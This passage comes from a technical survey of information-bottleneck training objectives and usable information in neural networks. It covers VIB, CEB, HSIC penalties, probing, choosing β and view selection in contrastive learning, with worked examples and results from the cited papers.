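### Training and results

The decodable information bottleneck is the corresponding training objective. It maximises the usable information about the label minus β times the average usable information about arbitrary labellings. Dubois and colleagues optimise it as follows:

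1. Attach an ordinary label classifier, or head, to the encoder.
2. Number the images within each class and treat each digit as an arbitrary label. Cat number 627 gets the labels 0, 6, 2 and 7. Attach one more head of the same architecture for each digit.
3. Train these heads to predict the digits, but reverse the sign of their gradients in the encoder, so that it learns to make the digits unpredictable.

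The encoder could make the digit heads fail by changing the scale of Z faster than they adapt. Dubois and colleagues prevent this by normalizing each batch of representations to mean zero and variance one and updating the digit heads five times per batch.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by freezing each encoder and training a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units on top. They also searched for the worst case, a classifier that fits the training data but does as badly as possible on the test images. The table shows test log-losses, where assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.30 nats.

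| Encoder training | Ordinary classifier | Worst classifier found |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Weight decay | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Variational bottleneck | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Decodable bottleneck, 2-unit digit heads | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Decodable bottleneck, 128-unit digit heads | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Decodable bottleneck, 8,192-unit digit heads | 1.74 | 1.94 |

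The best result came from digit heads that matched the final classifier. The worst classifier was then only 0.03 nats worse than the ordinary one, as the theorem predicts for a nearly V-minimal representation. The experiment excluded other sources of regularisation, such as large learning rates. When the encoder and classifier were trained together, as is standard, the gains were small. Accuracy on MNIST was 98.69%, against 98.68% with dropout and 98.29% without regularisation. On CIFAR-10 images with digits overlaid as distractors, dropout did better, at 48.9% against 48.1%.

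Dubois and colleagues also compared 562 convolutional networks that all fitted their training data. They measured how well the later layers could decode arbitrary labellings from an internal representation, and found a rank correlation of 0.47 between this measure and the gap between training and test accuracy. The best alternative measure, the sharpness of the loss around the trained weights, reached 0.39 in their experiments but 0.48 in the study that had proposed the comparison, so the advantage over sharpness is uncertain.

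These results date from 2020 and come from small image networks. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) extends the idea to encoders trained without labels. It covers tasks that give the same label to equivalent inputs, such as a photograph and a cropped copy. If the classifier applied to the representation is unrestricted, the representation only has to determine which group of equivalent inputs occurred. A linear classifier may be unable to use that information, and even when a perfect linear classifier exists, training on few examples may not find it. The more recent work below uses usable information to measure representations and datasets, not as a training objective.

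### Probing and estimation

Probing is the common way to measure usable information in a network. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a small classifier on one layer's outputs and tests it on fresh examples. H(Y) minus the probe's expected loss, the earlier lower bound on I(Z;Y), is also a lower bound on I_V(Z→Y). *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats the score of a logistic-regression probe as an approximation to mutual information. Such a score measures linearly usable information, so the approximation can fail completely, as in the XOR example, where a linear probe of (a, b) would extract no information about the label.

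We can also compute the gain from Z for a single example. Like pointwise information, this gain can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative gain as a sign that the model would do better to ignore the input.

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information because the search covers only the predictors in V. Xu and colleagues prove that if every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N examples has an error of at most

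4R_N + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N ).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With B = 6.9 nats and a million examples, the second term is 0.045 nats at 99% confidence. McAllester and Stratos's ceiling does not apply, because the estimate only concerns predictors in V. For well-encrypted text and an ordinary language model, an estimate near zero is correct.

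The guarantee weakens as the family grows. A family that can memorise every example has a large R_N, which brings back the problem of counting photographs that each occur once. The minimality half of the decodable bottleneck also lacks a useful guarantee. Dubois and colleagues give an error bound containing the term β log K, where K is the number of classes. This term does not shrink with more data and equals the penalty's maximum value. They call the bound loose and suggest how to tighten it.

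### Objections

The main objection to usable information is that it depends on V. A larger family can always extract at least as much, so a small probe may miss information that the network's next layer could use. But a large probe can learn the task itself. In the XOR example, a probe with a hidden layer extracts the full bit from the raw pair, so its success does not show that an encoder has computed a⊕b.

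In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) compared two ways of predicting a model's eventual output from the same intermediate states, using two models with 32 billion parameters. The logit lens, which applies the model's own final readout to an intermediate layer, could hardly predict the output until the last layers. A trained affine map followed by the same readout ranked that output first about 20% of the time from layer 1, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Some of this success may come from the map learning which tokens tend to follow the current one.

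The dependence on V is more serious for minimality, because an attacker can use a predictor outside the family that the encoder was trained against. In the example with points near ±1, the encoder is minimal for logistic regression, yet the distance from ±1 reveals b exactly. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in methods for removing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a representation. Features trained to defeat one kind of classifier usually leaked more about the attribute to other kinds. In one case a two-layer network recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

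The same issue affects comparisons between networks. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, analyse stitching, which trains a small map from one network's layer into the remaining layers of another. They prove that if the stitched network has a higher log-loss than the second network, the increase equals the usable information about the label that the second network's layer adds to the first network's layer. Two representations can therefore differ when only simple maps are allowed and be equivalent when the maps are more flexible.

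Even with a fixed family of predictors, a raw score can be misleading. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing it with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The test case was a transformer that combines the results of several studies into one estimate. When the data shifted, the R² of a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the shift and 82% after it, so the drop in R² reflects the change in the data rather than a worse representation.

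A layer can also contain usable information that does not affect the network's output. *Use and usability* (Lange, Richmond et al., 2026), a review covering neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, distinguishes between representations that carry information, those that carry it in a usable format and those that later processing uses. A probe can show only that predictors in its family can use the information. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, such as removing the information from the layer and checking whether the output changes.

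## Training objectives that approximate minimal sufficiency

The bottleneck algorithm needs the full table of p(x,y), which we don't have for photographs. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent on a loss computed from batches of examples. The methods below therefore replace the two information terms with bounds or substitutes that can be computed and optimized this way, which affects what we can claim about the trained representation.

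### The variational information bottleneck

Alexander Alemi, Ian Fischer, Joshua Dillon and Kevin Murphy introduced the most widely used loss, VIB, in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. VIB adds two distributions to the encoder p(z|x).

The first is a decoder q(y|z), a classifier that reads Z. The background section showed that H(Y) minus the decoder's log-loss is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) writes the bound with its exact slack:

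I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − E[ −log q(y|z) ] + E[ D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ]

The last term is the head error.

Retained information needs an upper bound, because the objective penalises it. By definition I(X;Z) is the average of log p(z|x)/p(z), and the difficulty is p(z), which averages the encoder's output over every possible input. VIB replaces it with a simple distribution r(z), usually a standard Gaussian with independent components. Since

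log p(z|x)/p(z) = log p(z|x)/r(z) − log p(z)/r(z),

averaging both sides over inputs and codes gives

I(X;Z) = E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] − D( p(z) ‖ r(z) ).

The rate, which is the average of D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) over x, equals I(X;Z) + D( p(z) ‖ r(z) ). A divergence is never negative, so the rate is at least I(X;Z).

The loss is the decoder's log-loss plus β times the rate. Substituting the two identities shows what it contains:

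loss = H(Y) − [ I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ] + E[ D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ] + β D( p(z) ‖ r(z) )

The expression in square brackets is the bottleneck objective, and H(Y) is a constant. Training can therefore lower the loss by improving the representation, improving the decoder, or moving the overall distribution of codes closer to r(z). The last can happen without changing what Z retains.

### The training loop

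For a code with K components, one training step runs as follows:

1. Feed a batch of inputs to the encoder, which outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component.
2. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε and set z = μ + σε. Gradients can pass through μ and σ because the distribution of ε does not depend on the weights.
3. Feed z to the decoder and compute −log q(y|z) for the correct label.
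4. Compute the divergence of the encoder's Gaussian from r(z), which is the sum over components of ½( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).
5. Average the log-loss plus β times the divergence over the batch, and update both networks by gradient descent.

A component with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes

½( 4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386 ) = 2.32 nats.

In the three-bit example, suppose the code has one component, with mean +2 when a = 1 and −2 when a = 0. Every input then has a rate of 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. The two Gaussians hardly overlap, so Z retains almost exactly 1 bit. The other 2.34 bits are slack, because the distribution of Z has two narrow peaks, unlike a standard Gaussian.

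Rescaling the code removes part of that slack. With means of ±0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.243, the peaks are just as far apart relative to the noise, so Z still retains 1 bit, but the rate falls to 2.04 bits. No rescaling gives a lower rate with this r(z).

### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits in 2016, using a 256-component code and a logistic regression decoder. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images that each method misclassified.

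| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% |
| Dropout | 1.34% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% (1.17% in earlier work) |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% (1.23% in earlier work) |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% |

The method misclassifies 25 fewer images than the baseline and four fewer than the best earlier result. Alemi and colleagues concluded only that it is a decent regulariser.

The error rose steeply once β passed about 0.01. The paper attributes the rise to the code retaining less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too little to distinguish ten digits. The best models had β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits.

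The best models may therefore have kept 3 to 30 times the 3.3 bits they needed, or the rate may have been mostly slack, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone. If X is one of the 60,000 training images chosen at random, I(X;Z) cannot exceed log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits, so at a rate of 100 bits at least 84 are slack. This limit does not apply to new images.

On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a similar model on features from an existing network that classified 80.4% of validation images correctly. VIB with β = 0.01 reached 80.12% at a rate of about 45 bits, compared with 78.87% at more than 10,000 bits when β was zero and 78.75% for a deterministic version. The penalty improved accuracy, but none of the three models matched the original network.

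Robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, improved more. In one test, an attacker tried to get each of 30 ImageNet photographs classified as a soccer ball. The attacker succeeded all 30 times against the deterministic model but only 17 times against the VIB model. The VIB model still misclassified all 30 photographs, though usually after larger changes to the image.

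When β was close to zero, the encoder learned to make its noise tiny. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini, 2023) describes how, as the noise vanishes, the retained information grows at a rate proportional to the number of code dimensions. A smooth encoder then compresses only through the number of dimensions in its code.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

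VIB penalises all of I(X;Z), including the part that predicts the label. The conditional entropy bottleneck, or CEB, penalises only the information beyond the target:

maximise I(Z;Y) − λ I(X;Z|Y)

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) presents its objective as a way to reach the point where I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Such a point exists when labels are noiseless, but not in the three-bit example.

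The new penalty does not change which representations are optimal. Since I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), the objective is a rescaled bottleneck with β = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. What changes is the bound. CEB replaces r(z) with a learned distribution q(z|y) for each class and uses

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ E[ log p(z|x)/q(z|y) ],

with slack E[ D( p(z|y) ‖ q(z|y) ) ]. The encoder still never sees the label, which enters only through the penalty during training.

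Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, give a simple version for existing classifiers. They replace the final layer with one that outputs d numbers f(x), add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and classify the result. Each class has a learned centre μ_y, and the penalty averages to

(λ/2) ‖ f(x) − μ_y ‖².

In this form CEB amounts to noise plus a pull towards the class average.

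The next table compares the two bounds, in bits, for one-component codes in a version of the three-bit example without labelling mistakes, so Y = a. VIB uses a standard Gaussian for r(z), and CEB uses the best single Gaussian for each class.

| Code | I(X;Z) | VIB rate | I(X;Z\|Y) | CEB bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means ±2, deviation 0.5 | 1 | 3.34 | 0 | 0 |
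| Means ±0.97, deviation 0.243 | 1 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Means ±0.4 and ±1.2, deviation 0.1 | 2 | 3.19 | 1 | 2.04 |

In the last row, the sign of the mean gives a and its size gives b. This code retains an irrelevant bit but has a lower VIB rate than the second code, which is minimal sufficient. CEB ranks the two correctly, although its bound for the last code is also loose.

Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as the tighter approximation of the bottleneck, but whether it is tighter depends on the choice of r(z). If we derive both r(z) and the decoder from the class distributions q(z|y) by Bayes' rule, the two losses are identical apart from a constant and a scale factor. Fischer derives the matching condition for λ = 1 and argues that r(z) is harder to learn in practice because it receives information about the label only indirectly. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), which compares several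 such objectives, suggests that CEB's advantage may come from its greater flexibility.

Fischer tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs in ten classes, with 60 networks that differed only in their objective and λ. CEB was more accurate and more robust than VIB at every setting, even though VIB used a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians for r(z). With λ = 1, both methods had an estimated I(X;Z) of 2.3 nats, which matches ln 10. This estimate is a minibatch lower bound, so it cannot rule out additional retained information. The CEB penalty is an upper bound on that additional information, so a value near zero would be stronger evidence of minimality.

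In another test, Fischer gave the clothing images fixed random labels. The deterministic networks memorised them after about 40 epochs, but the VIB and CEB networks did not learn them at all unless λ was about 0.0025 or less. Fischer takes this as evidence that compression prevents memorisation. But each training image has exactly one label, so a representation that memorises the labels gets the best possible bottleneck score on the training set for any β between 0 and 1. The networks did not find this solution, so the explanation must involve the training process as well as the objective.

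On CIFAR-10, Fischer's best large network reached 97.51% accuracy with λ = 1 and 97.06% with λ = 0.007. Each figure is the best of three runs, selected on test accuracy.

### A measure for deterministic networks

VIB and CEB both need a random encoder, since I(X;Z) is usually infinite without noise. In *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, Milan Cvitkovic and Günther Koliander keep the network deterministic and replace mutual information with a quantity they call conserved differential information:

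C(X, f(X)) = h(f(X)) − E[ log J_f(X) ]

Here h is differential entropy, and J_f measures how much f locally stretches or shrinks volume. When f is a function of one number, J_f is the absolute value of the slope of f.

Let X be uniform between 0 and 1. The functions X/2 and |X − ½| both have outputs uniform between 0 and ½, so both outputs have an entropy of −1 bit. X/2 halves every distance, so its second term is +1 bit and C is 0, which equals the entropy of X. |X − ½| has slope ±1, so its second term is 0 and C is −1 bit. C is one bit lower for |X − ½| because this function discards which half of the interval X came from.

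Cvitkovic and Koliander prove that further processing never raises C and leaves it unchanged only if the processing is invertible almost everywhere. Minimising C among sufficient representations therefore gives one that no further non-invertible processing can compress without losing sufficiency. Their loss is

H(Y|f(X)) + β C(X, f(X)),

which they optimise with a learned density for each class, as in CEB. With noiseless labels a minimal sufficient representation takes only one value per class. Both terms of C are then infinite, so training can approach that representation but the loss is undefined there.

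Computing J_f requires the network's full matrix of derivatives. Doing so for only a tenth of each batch still about doubled training time. The table shows the mean accuracy (%) of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 over four runs.

| Training | 2,500 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 37.4 | 67.8 |
| VIB, β = 0.0001 | 34.0 | 67.1 |
| VIB, β = 0 | 35.3 | 68.0 |
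| Minimal achievable statistics, β = 0.0001 | 39.1 | 68.9 |
| Minimal achievable statistics, β = 0 | 39.7 | 69.0 |

The method beat ordinary training, but it did as well with β = 0, which removes the compression term. Cvitkovic and Koliander attribute the gain to the class densities that produce the network's output. A small fully connected network showed no gain.

### Kernel dependence penalties

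Another way to avoid mutual information is to measure dependence by comparing similarities. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) does this with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. HSIC is large when similar inputs tend to have similar codes.

For variables with few values, we can use a kernel that is 1 when two values are equal and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then the sum of the squared differences between the joint probabilities and the products of the marginal probabilities. For a and Y in the three-bit example, all four differences have a magnitude of 0.2, so HSIC is 0.16. For a and an exact copy of a, it is 0.25. Neither number is in bits, and there is no known formula for converting HSIC to mutual information.

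Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, train each layer to minimise

HSIC(Z,X) − 500 × HSIC(Z,Y),

using a normalised version of the measure. Each layer has its own loss, so no gradients pass between layers. A conventional output layer, trained afterwards, turns the last code into class probabilities.

With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. Its estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N whatever the dimension, which avoids the sample-size problem of mutual information. However, HSIC depends on the kernel's width, because the kernel treats points much closer together than the width as identical and points much further apart as all equally different. Unlike mutual information, HSIC can therefore change when a layer merely rescales its output.

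In a residual network with five blocks, the method reached 98.8% on MNIST, 88.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.4%, 87.6% and 56.5% for ordinary training over the same short period. Ma and colleagues did not tune either method heavily. They found that combining networks with three different kernel widths worked better than using any single width.

### Computing the curve with one network

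VIB can also estimate the bottleneck curve, but its slack makes the estimate too pessimistic. *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the slack by rewriting the problem.

They start from the equation for the best encoder given p(z) and p(y|z), and substitute it into the objective, which eliminates the encoder. Two unknowns remain, the distribution of codes and the decoder. Any continuous code distribution is the result of applying some function to standard Gaussian noise, and a decoder can absorb that function. So the code distribution can be a fixed Gaussian, and only the decoder r(y|z) has to be learned:

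minimise −E_x log E_z exp( (1/β) Σ p(y|x) log r(y|z) ), summed over y

The minimum equals that of I(X;Z) + (1/β) H(Y|Z), an equivalent form of the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a large enough network, the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows, but they do not show how many samples are needed.

On MNIST, the method's points lay almost exactly on the theoretical curve, clustered around the corner where I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(Y), while VIB only roughly approximated the curve. This test is easier than it appears because the input enters the loss only through p(y|x), which for MNIST is just the label, so the network never receives an image. The method computes the best achievable trade-off, but computing a code for a new digit would still require its label probabilities.

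### Recent systems

The newer work applies bottleneck penalties to specific parts of larger systems.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The concept scores often carry extra information about the image, known as leakage, which makes them misleading as explanations. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) adds a penalty on I(X;C), the mutual information between the input X and the layer of concept scores C. One version of the penalty bounds this information with cross-entropies, and the other estimates it directly.

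On bird photographs, the first version raised a standard model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered a leakage score from 4.69 to 2.01. An unrestricted classifier reached 91.9% accuracy. On a varied set of object photographs, direct estimation produced a larger gain, from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results on animal photographs were mixed, and some models lost accuracy.

The cause of these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. Galliamov and colleagues measured the information in each layer and found that some unregularised models had compressed the input more than the regularised ones, so lower I(X;C) cannot be the general reason for the improvement. They suggest that these unregularised models discarded useful information as well as irrelevant information.

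**Shorter reasoning.** Language models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, treat the reasoning as Z, the prompt as X and the correct answer as Y, and maximise

I(Z;Y|X) − β I(X;Z).

They condition on X because the model can still read the prompt when it answers, so the reasoning need not repeat it. However, I(Z;Y|X) is zero in Shannon's sense, because the model writes its reasoning Z from the prompt without seeing the correct answer Y, which makes Y – X – Z a Markov chain. The training instead increases usable information, meaning how well the model can extract the answer.

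In practice, the training reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus β times the surprise (negative log-probability) of the reasoning under a frozen language model that is not shown the prompt. This frozen model serves as r(z). A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats of surprise, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. If the frozen model gave every token the same probability, the penalty would be proportional to length, so ordinary length penalties are a special case.

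At the smaller of the two β values, 0.00005, reasoning with a total surprise of 2,000 nats reduces the reward by 0.1. This setting raised DeepScaleR-1.5B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points and shortened its reasoning by about 24%. A length-based method lowered the same model's accuracy by 13.8 points on one of the benchmarks.

**State-space models** process a sequence by updating a hidden state of fixed size. *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the state to be a minimal sufficient summary of the past for forecasting. The loss is the squared forecasting error plus λ times an estimate of the information the state retains about past inputs.

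On the ETTm2 benchmark series, forecasts were best at λ = 100, and adding spikes of noise to the test data then did just over a third as much damage as without the penalty. The best λ was 0.5 for weather data and 2 for another series, where it rose with forecast length.

Wang and colleagues call their estimate of retained information an upper bound, but it is a lower bound because it comes from a decoder that tries to reconstruct the current input from the state. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the input harder for that particular decoder to recover, without removing the information from the state. The robustness results are evidence that the penalty is useful, but not that the state is minimal.

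**Spiking networks.** The units of a spiking network communicate through brief pulses, which suits low-power hardware. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains such networks with a CEB-style penalty and a learned distribution for each class. On three image datasets, the resulting networks were more accurate under most kinds of noise than networks trained with standard or earlier bottleneck methods. They also fired less, which cut the calculated energy per image by 24.9% compared with an unpenalised network.

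### Choosing β and avoiding collapse

In theory, the choice of β hardly matters when labels are noiseless, but it does matter in training. On MNIST, VIB with 256 code components collapsed near β = 0.01, while Alemi and colleagues obtained good predictions at β = 0.1 with two components. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk trained a two-unit network on the same images with a different estimate of I(X;Z), and it collapsed at about β = 0.45. The collapse threshold therefore depends on the network and the bound as well as the data.

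Collapse means that the encoder outputs the same distribution for every input. The rate is then zero, and the decoder can only output the label frequencies. This state is hard to leave because the encoder and decoder have to change together. While the decoder ignores Z, any change to the encoder only raises the penalty, and while the encoder ignores X, the decoder gains nothing from using Z.

Larger networks can escape collapse more easily. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 networks of moderate size on CIFAR-10, with λ from 2.7 down to 0.007. Every network with λ above 0.37 collapsed to chance performance, although Fischer had successfully trained a larger network at λ = 1. The networks that trained successfully reached accuracies of 93.9% to 95.1%, compared with 94.4% without the penalty, and were generally more robust to attack at higher λ.

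No single value of β carries over between methods. The state-space loss adds λ times a number in nats to a squared error, so the size of λ depends on the units of the data. Massoli and colleagues' β is tiny because it multiplies a sum over thousands of tokens. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values, found the results inconclusive and used 0.5. Alemi and colleagues noticed that their best models used a β at which averaging the prediction over 12 noisy codes stopped improving on a single code. They suggested that this could identify a good β from the training data alone, but did not test it extensively.

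A practical way to choose β is to start with a small value and raise it in steps, recording the rate and the log-loss on held-out data for several random seeds. If the rate suddenly falls to zero and the log-loss jumps to H(Y), the representation has collapsed. Raising β gradually during training, after the decoder has learned to use the code, can also help prevent collapse.

### Reading the two numbers

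In VIB, the log-loss is an upper bound on the sufficiency gap, and the rate is an upper bound on the retained information, I(X;Z). Since I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), the rate is also an upper bound on the predictive information, I(Z;Y).

A low rate can therefore disprove sufficiency but not prove it. In a balanced ten-class task with noiseless labels, a rate of 2 bits means that Z has lost at least 1.3 of the 3.3 bits of information about the label. At a rate of zero, the lowest possible, Z has collapsed and carries no information about the input or the label.

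We can't tell from a high rate whether a representation is minimal, as the code with means ±2 shows. Because p(z|x) is known, we can often tighten the bound after training by fitting a more flexible r(z) to the codes of the frozen encoder, which leaves the representation unchanged. We can also use the minibatch upper bound if the codes of different inputs overlap enough.

The log-loss and the rate together can show that a representation is nearly minimal sufficient. If the log-loss on fresh data in the ten-class task is 0.05 nats and the rate is 2.5 nats, then Z has lost at most 0.05 nats about the label and retains at most 2.5 − 2.3 = 0.2 nats more than the minimum. For the MNIST models with a rate of 10 bits, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 10 − 3.3 = 6.7 unnecessary bits.

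## Choosing the target: what a minimal representation loses for other tasks

A representation that is minimal sufficient for one target can be useless for another. Let Z be minimal sufficient for the dog label, and let Y₂ be a second target that depends on Z only through the input. With finitely many inputs, Z determines the group S of inputs with the same label probabilities and depends on the input only through S. Therefore

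I(Z;Y₂) = I(S;Y₂).

In the three-bit example, S is a relabelling of a. If the second target is the lawn bit b, and b is independent of a, then Z carries no information about it. If dogs usually stand on lawns, so that b equals a 80% of the time, Z carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 of the 1 bit. The other 0.722 bits are lost to anyone who wants to recognise lawns. If the lawn is meant to be private, Z leaks 0.278 bits, which is the least that any representation sufficient for the dog label can leak.

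*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta et al., 2020) generalizes the problem with a theorem that if a representation discards any information about a discrete input, there is some label that the input predicts and the representation does not. When Z = a, the pair (b, c) is such a label. The proof works for deterministic encoders but not for all noisy ones. For example, if the input is a single fair bit and the encoder flips it 20% of the time, any label that depends on the input is also partly predictable from Z. The label constructed in the proof would depend on the encoder's random flips, which no real label does.

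In practice, the theorem means that an encoder can't safely discard information without some assumption about the tasks it will serve. The missing label may not be one that anyone would care about.

### A second view instead of a label

Representations are often learned before anyone has chosen a task or collected labels. A common substitute for the target is a second view of the same thing, such as another crop of a photograph or its caption. The definitions of sufficiency and minimality still apply, with the first view V₁ as the input and the second view V₂ as the target.

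Contrastive learning trains encoders this way. SimCLR, a standard method for images, makes two copies of each photograph by randomly cropping it and distorting its colours, then trains one encoder with the InfoNCE loss to match the copies.

Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, make the connection to sufficiency precise. The best possible critic outputs the pointwise information between the views, and an encoder's excess contrastive loss is approximately an upper bound on its sufficiency gap. They then bound the squared error on a later task by a constant times

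B² √(sufficiency gap) + ε,

where B limits the size of the quantity to be predicted. The term ε is the average squared change in that quantity when the random distortion is applied to the input. If the task is to output 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, and cropping removes the dog from 5% of all photographs, ε is 0.05. More contrastive training cannot reduce this term.

This bound does not favor minimal representations, since an encoder that copies its input has a gap of zero. The size of the representation matters only when a predictor has to learn from labelled examples. For linear regression on m examples, Lin and Mei's bound has an additional term proportional to p log m / m, where p is the number of components in the representation.

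Their guarantee that training makes the gap small is weaker than it first appears, because it assumes that the ratio of densities inside the pointwise information never exceeds a constant, and the error grows with a power of that constant. If the views share 10 nats of information, the constant must be at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### What the views have to share

A second view is a good substitute for a label only if it shares with the first view the information the task needs. This table gives amounts in bits for the three-bit example, with the noisy dog label as one task and the lawn bit b as another.

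| View 1 | View 2 | Minimal Z from view 1 | About the dog label | About the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | (a, c) | a | 0.531 | 0 |
| (a, b) | (b, c) | b | 0 | 1 |
| (a, b) | (a, b) | (a, b) | 0.531 | 1 |
| a | b | constant | 0 | 0 |

Federici and colleagues call V₁ redundant for a target Y when I(V₁;Y|V₂) = 0, which means that V₁ adds nothing about Y for someone who already has V₂. If each view is redundant given the other, any representation of V₁ that is sufficient for V₂ predicts Y as well as both views together. Everything the views do not share can then be discarded safely. When the condition fails, the loss of predictive information is at most

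I(V₁;V₂|Z) + I(V₁;Y|V₂) + I(V₂;Y|V₁).

The first term is the sufficiency gap for the second view, and the other two measure how far the views are from redundancy. The method reduces to the supervised bottleneck if the views share only the label information, and it can't discard anything if the views are identical.

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off as three regimes. Views that share too little lose information about the task, and views that share too much keep irrelevant detail. The "sweet spot" is between these, where both views are sufficient for the label and share exactly I(X;Y) bits. With noisy labels, the sweet spot is usually impossible, because any view that is sufficient for the label determines the group S, so two such views share at least H(S) bits. In the three-bit example, H(S) is 1 bit and I(X;Y)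 is 0.531 bits.

*Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) points out that much work on multiple views combines redundancy with the assumption that the views are independent given the label, although such independence does not imply redundancy. For example, let Y be a fair bit and let each view be a copy of it with an independent 10% chance of a flip. The views are independent given Y, but one view carries 0.531 bits about Y and both together carry 0.742, so each provides 0.211 bits that the other lacks.

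Redundancy also does not extend from pairs to larger sets. Federici and colleagues take three independent fair bits as the views and let Y be 1 when the first and third differ. The first and second views are redundant for Y, because neither gives any information about Y even when the other is known, and the same is true of the second and third. But the first and third together determine Y. *RePercENT* (2026) handles many views by comparing each one with all the others at once, and this example fails that test.

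### Experiments on the choice of views

Tian and colleagues controlled what information two views shared. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph. The first view was a sequence of frames, and the second was a single image that shared only chosen factors with a later frame. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear head for each of three tasks. Guessing would give a 90% error rate on either classification task.

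| Factors the views shared | Digit errors | Background errors | Digit position, error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Supervised training | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

The first three rows show that the best views depend on the task. The row for all three factors shows a different failure. Although the views shared the digit, a linear head could hardly recover it, so the learned representation was not sufficient in any usable sense. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background served as a shortcut. The ceiling on InfoNCE makes this plausible, because once the background identifies the right partner in the batch, also learning the digit barely lowers the loss.

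*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* took two square patches from the same photograph and varied the distance between them. Accuracy on two image-classification datasets peaked at an offset of 128 pixels and was lower when the patches were closer together or farther apart. The paper also used stronger distortions to reduce the information shared by two views of each image. A linear classifier trained on the resulting ImageNet features reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

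Federici and colleagues added a penalty on information that the two views do not share, measured as the average divergence between the two encoders' output distributions for a matched pair. On Flickr photographs paired with user tags, a strong penalty greatly improved classification when few labels were available but slightly worsened it when all were used. They attribute the worse result to the loss of topic information that only one view contained.

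### The objection to minimality in contrastive learning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, argued that the redundancy assumption is too optimistic. A video and its soundtrack may share enough to identify a speaker but too little to track an object across the screen. For a later task T, their theorem states that

I(V₁;T) = I(Z_min;T) + I(V₁;T|V₂),

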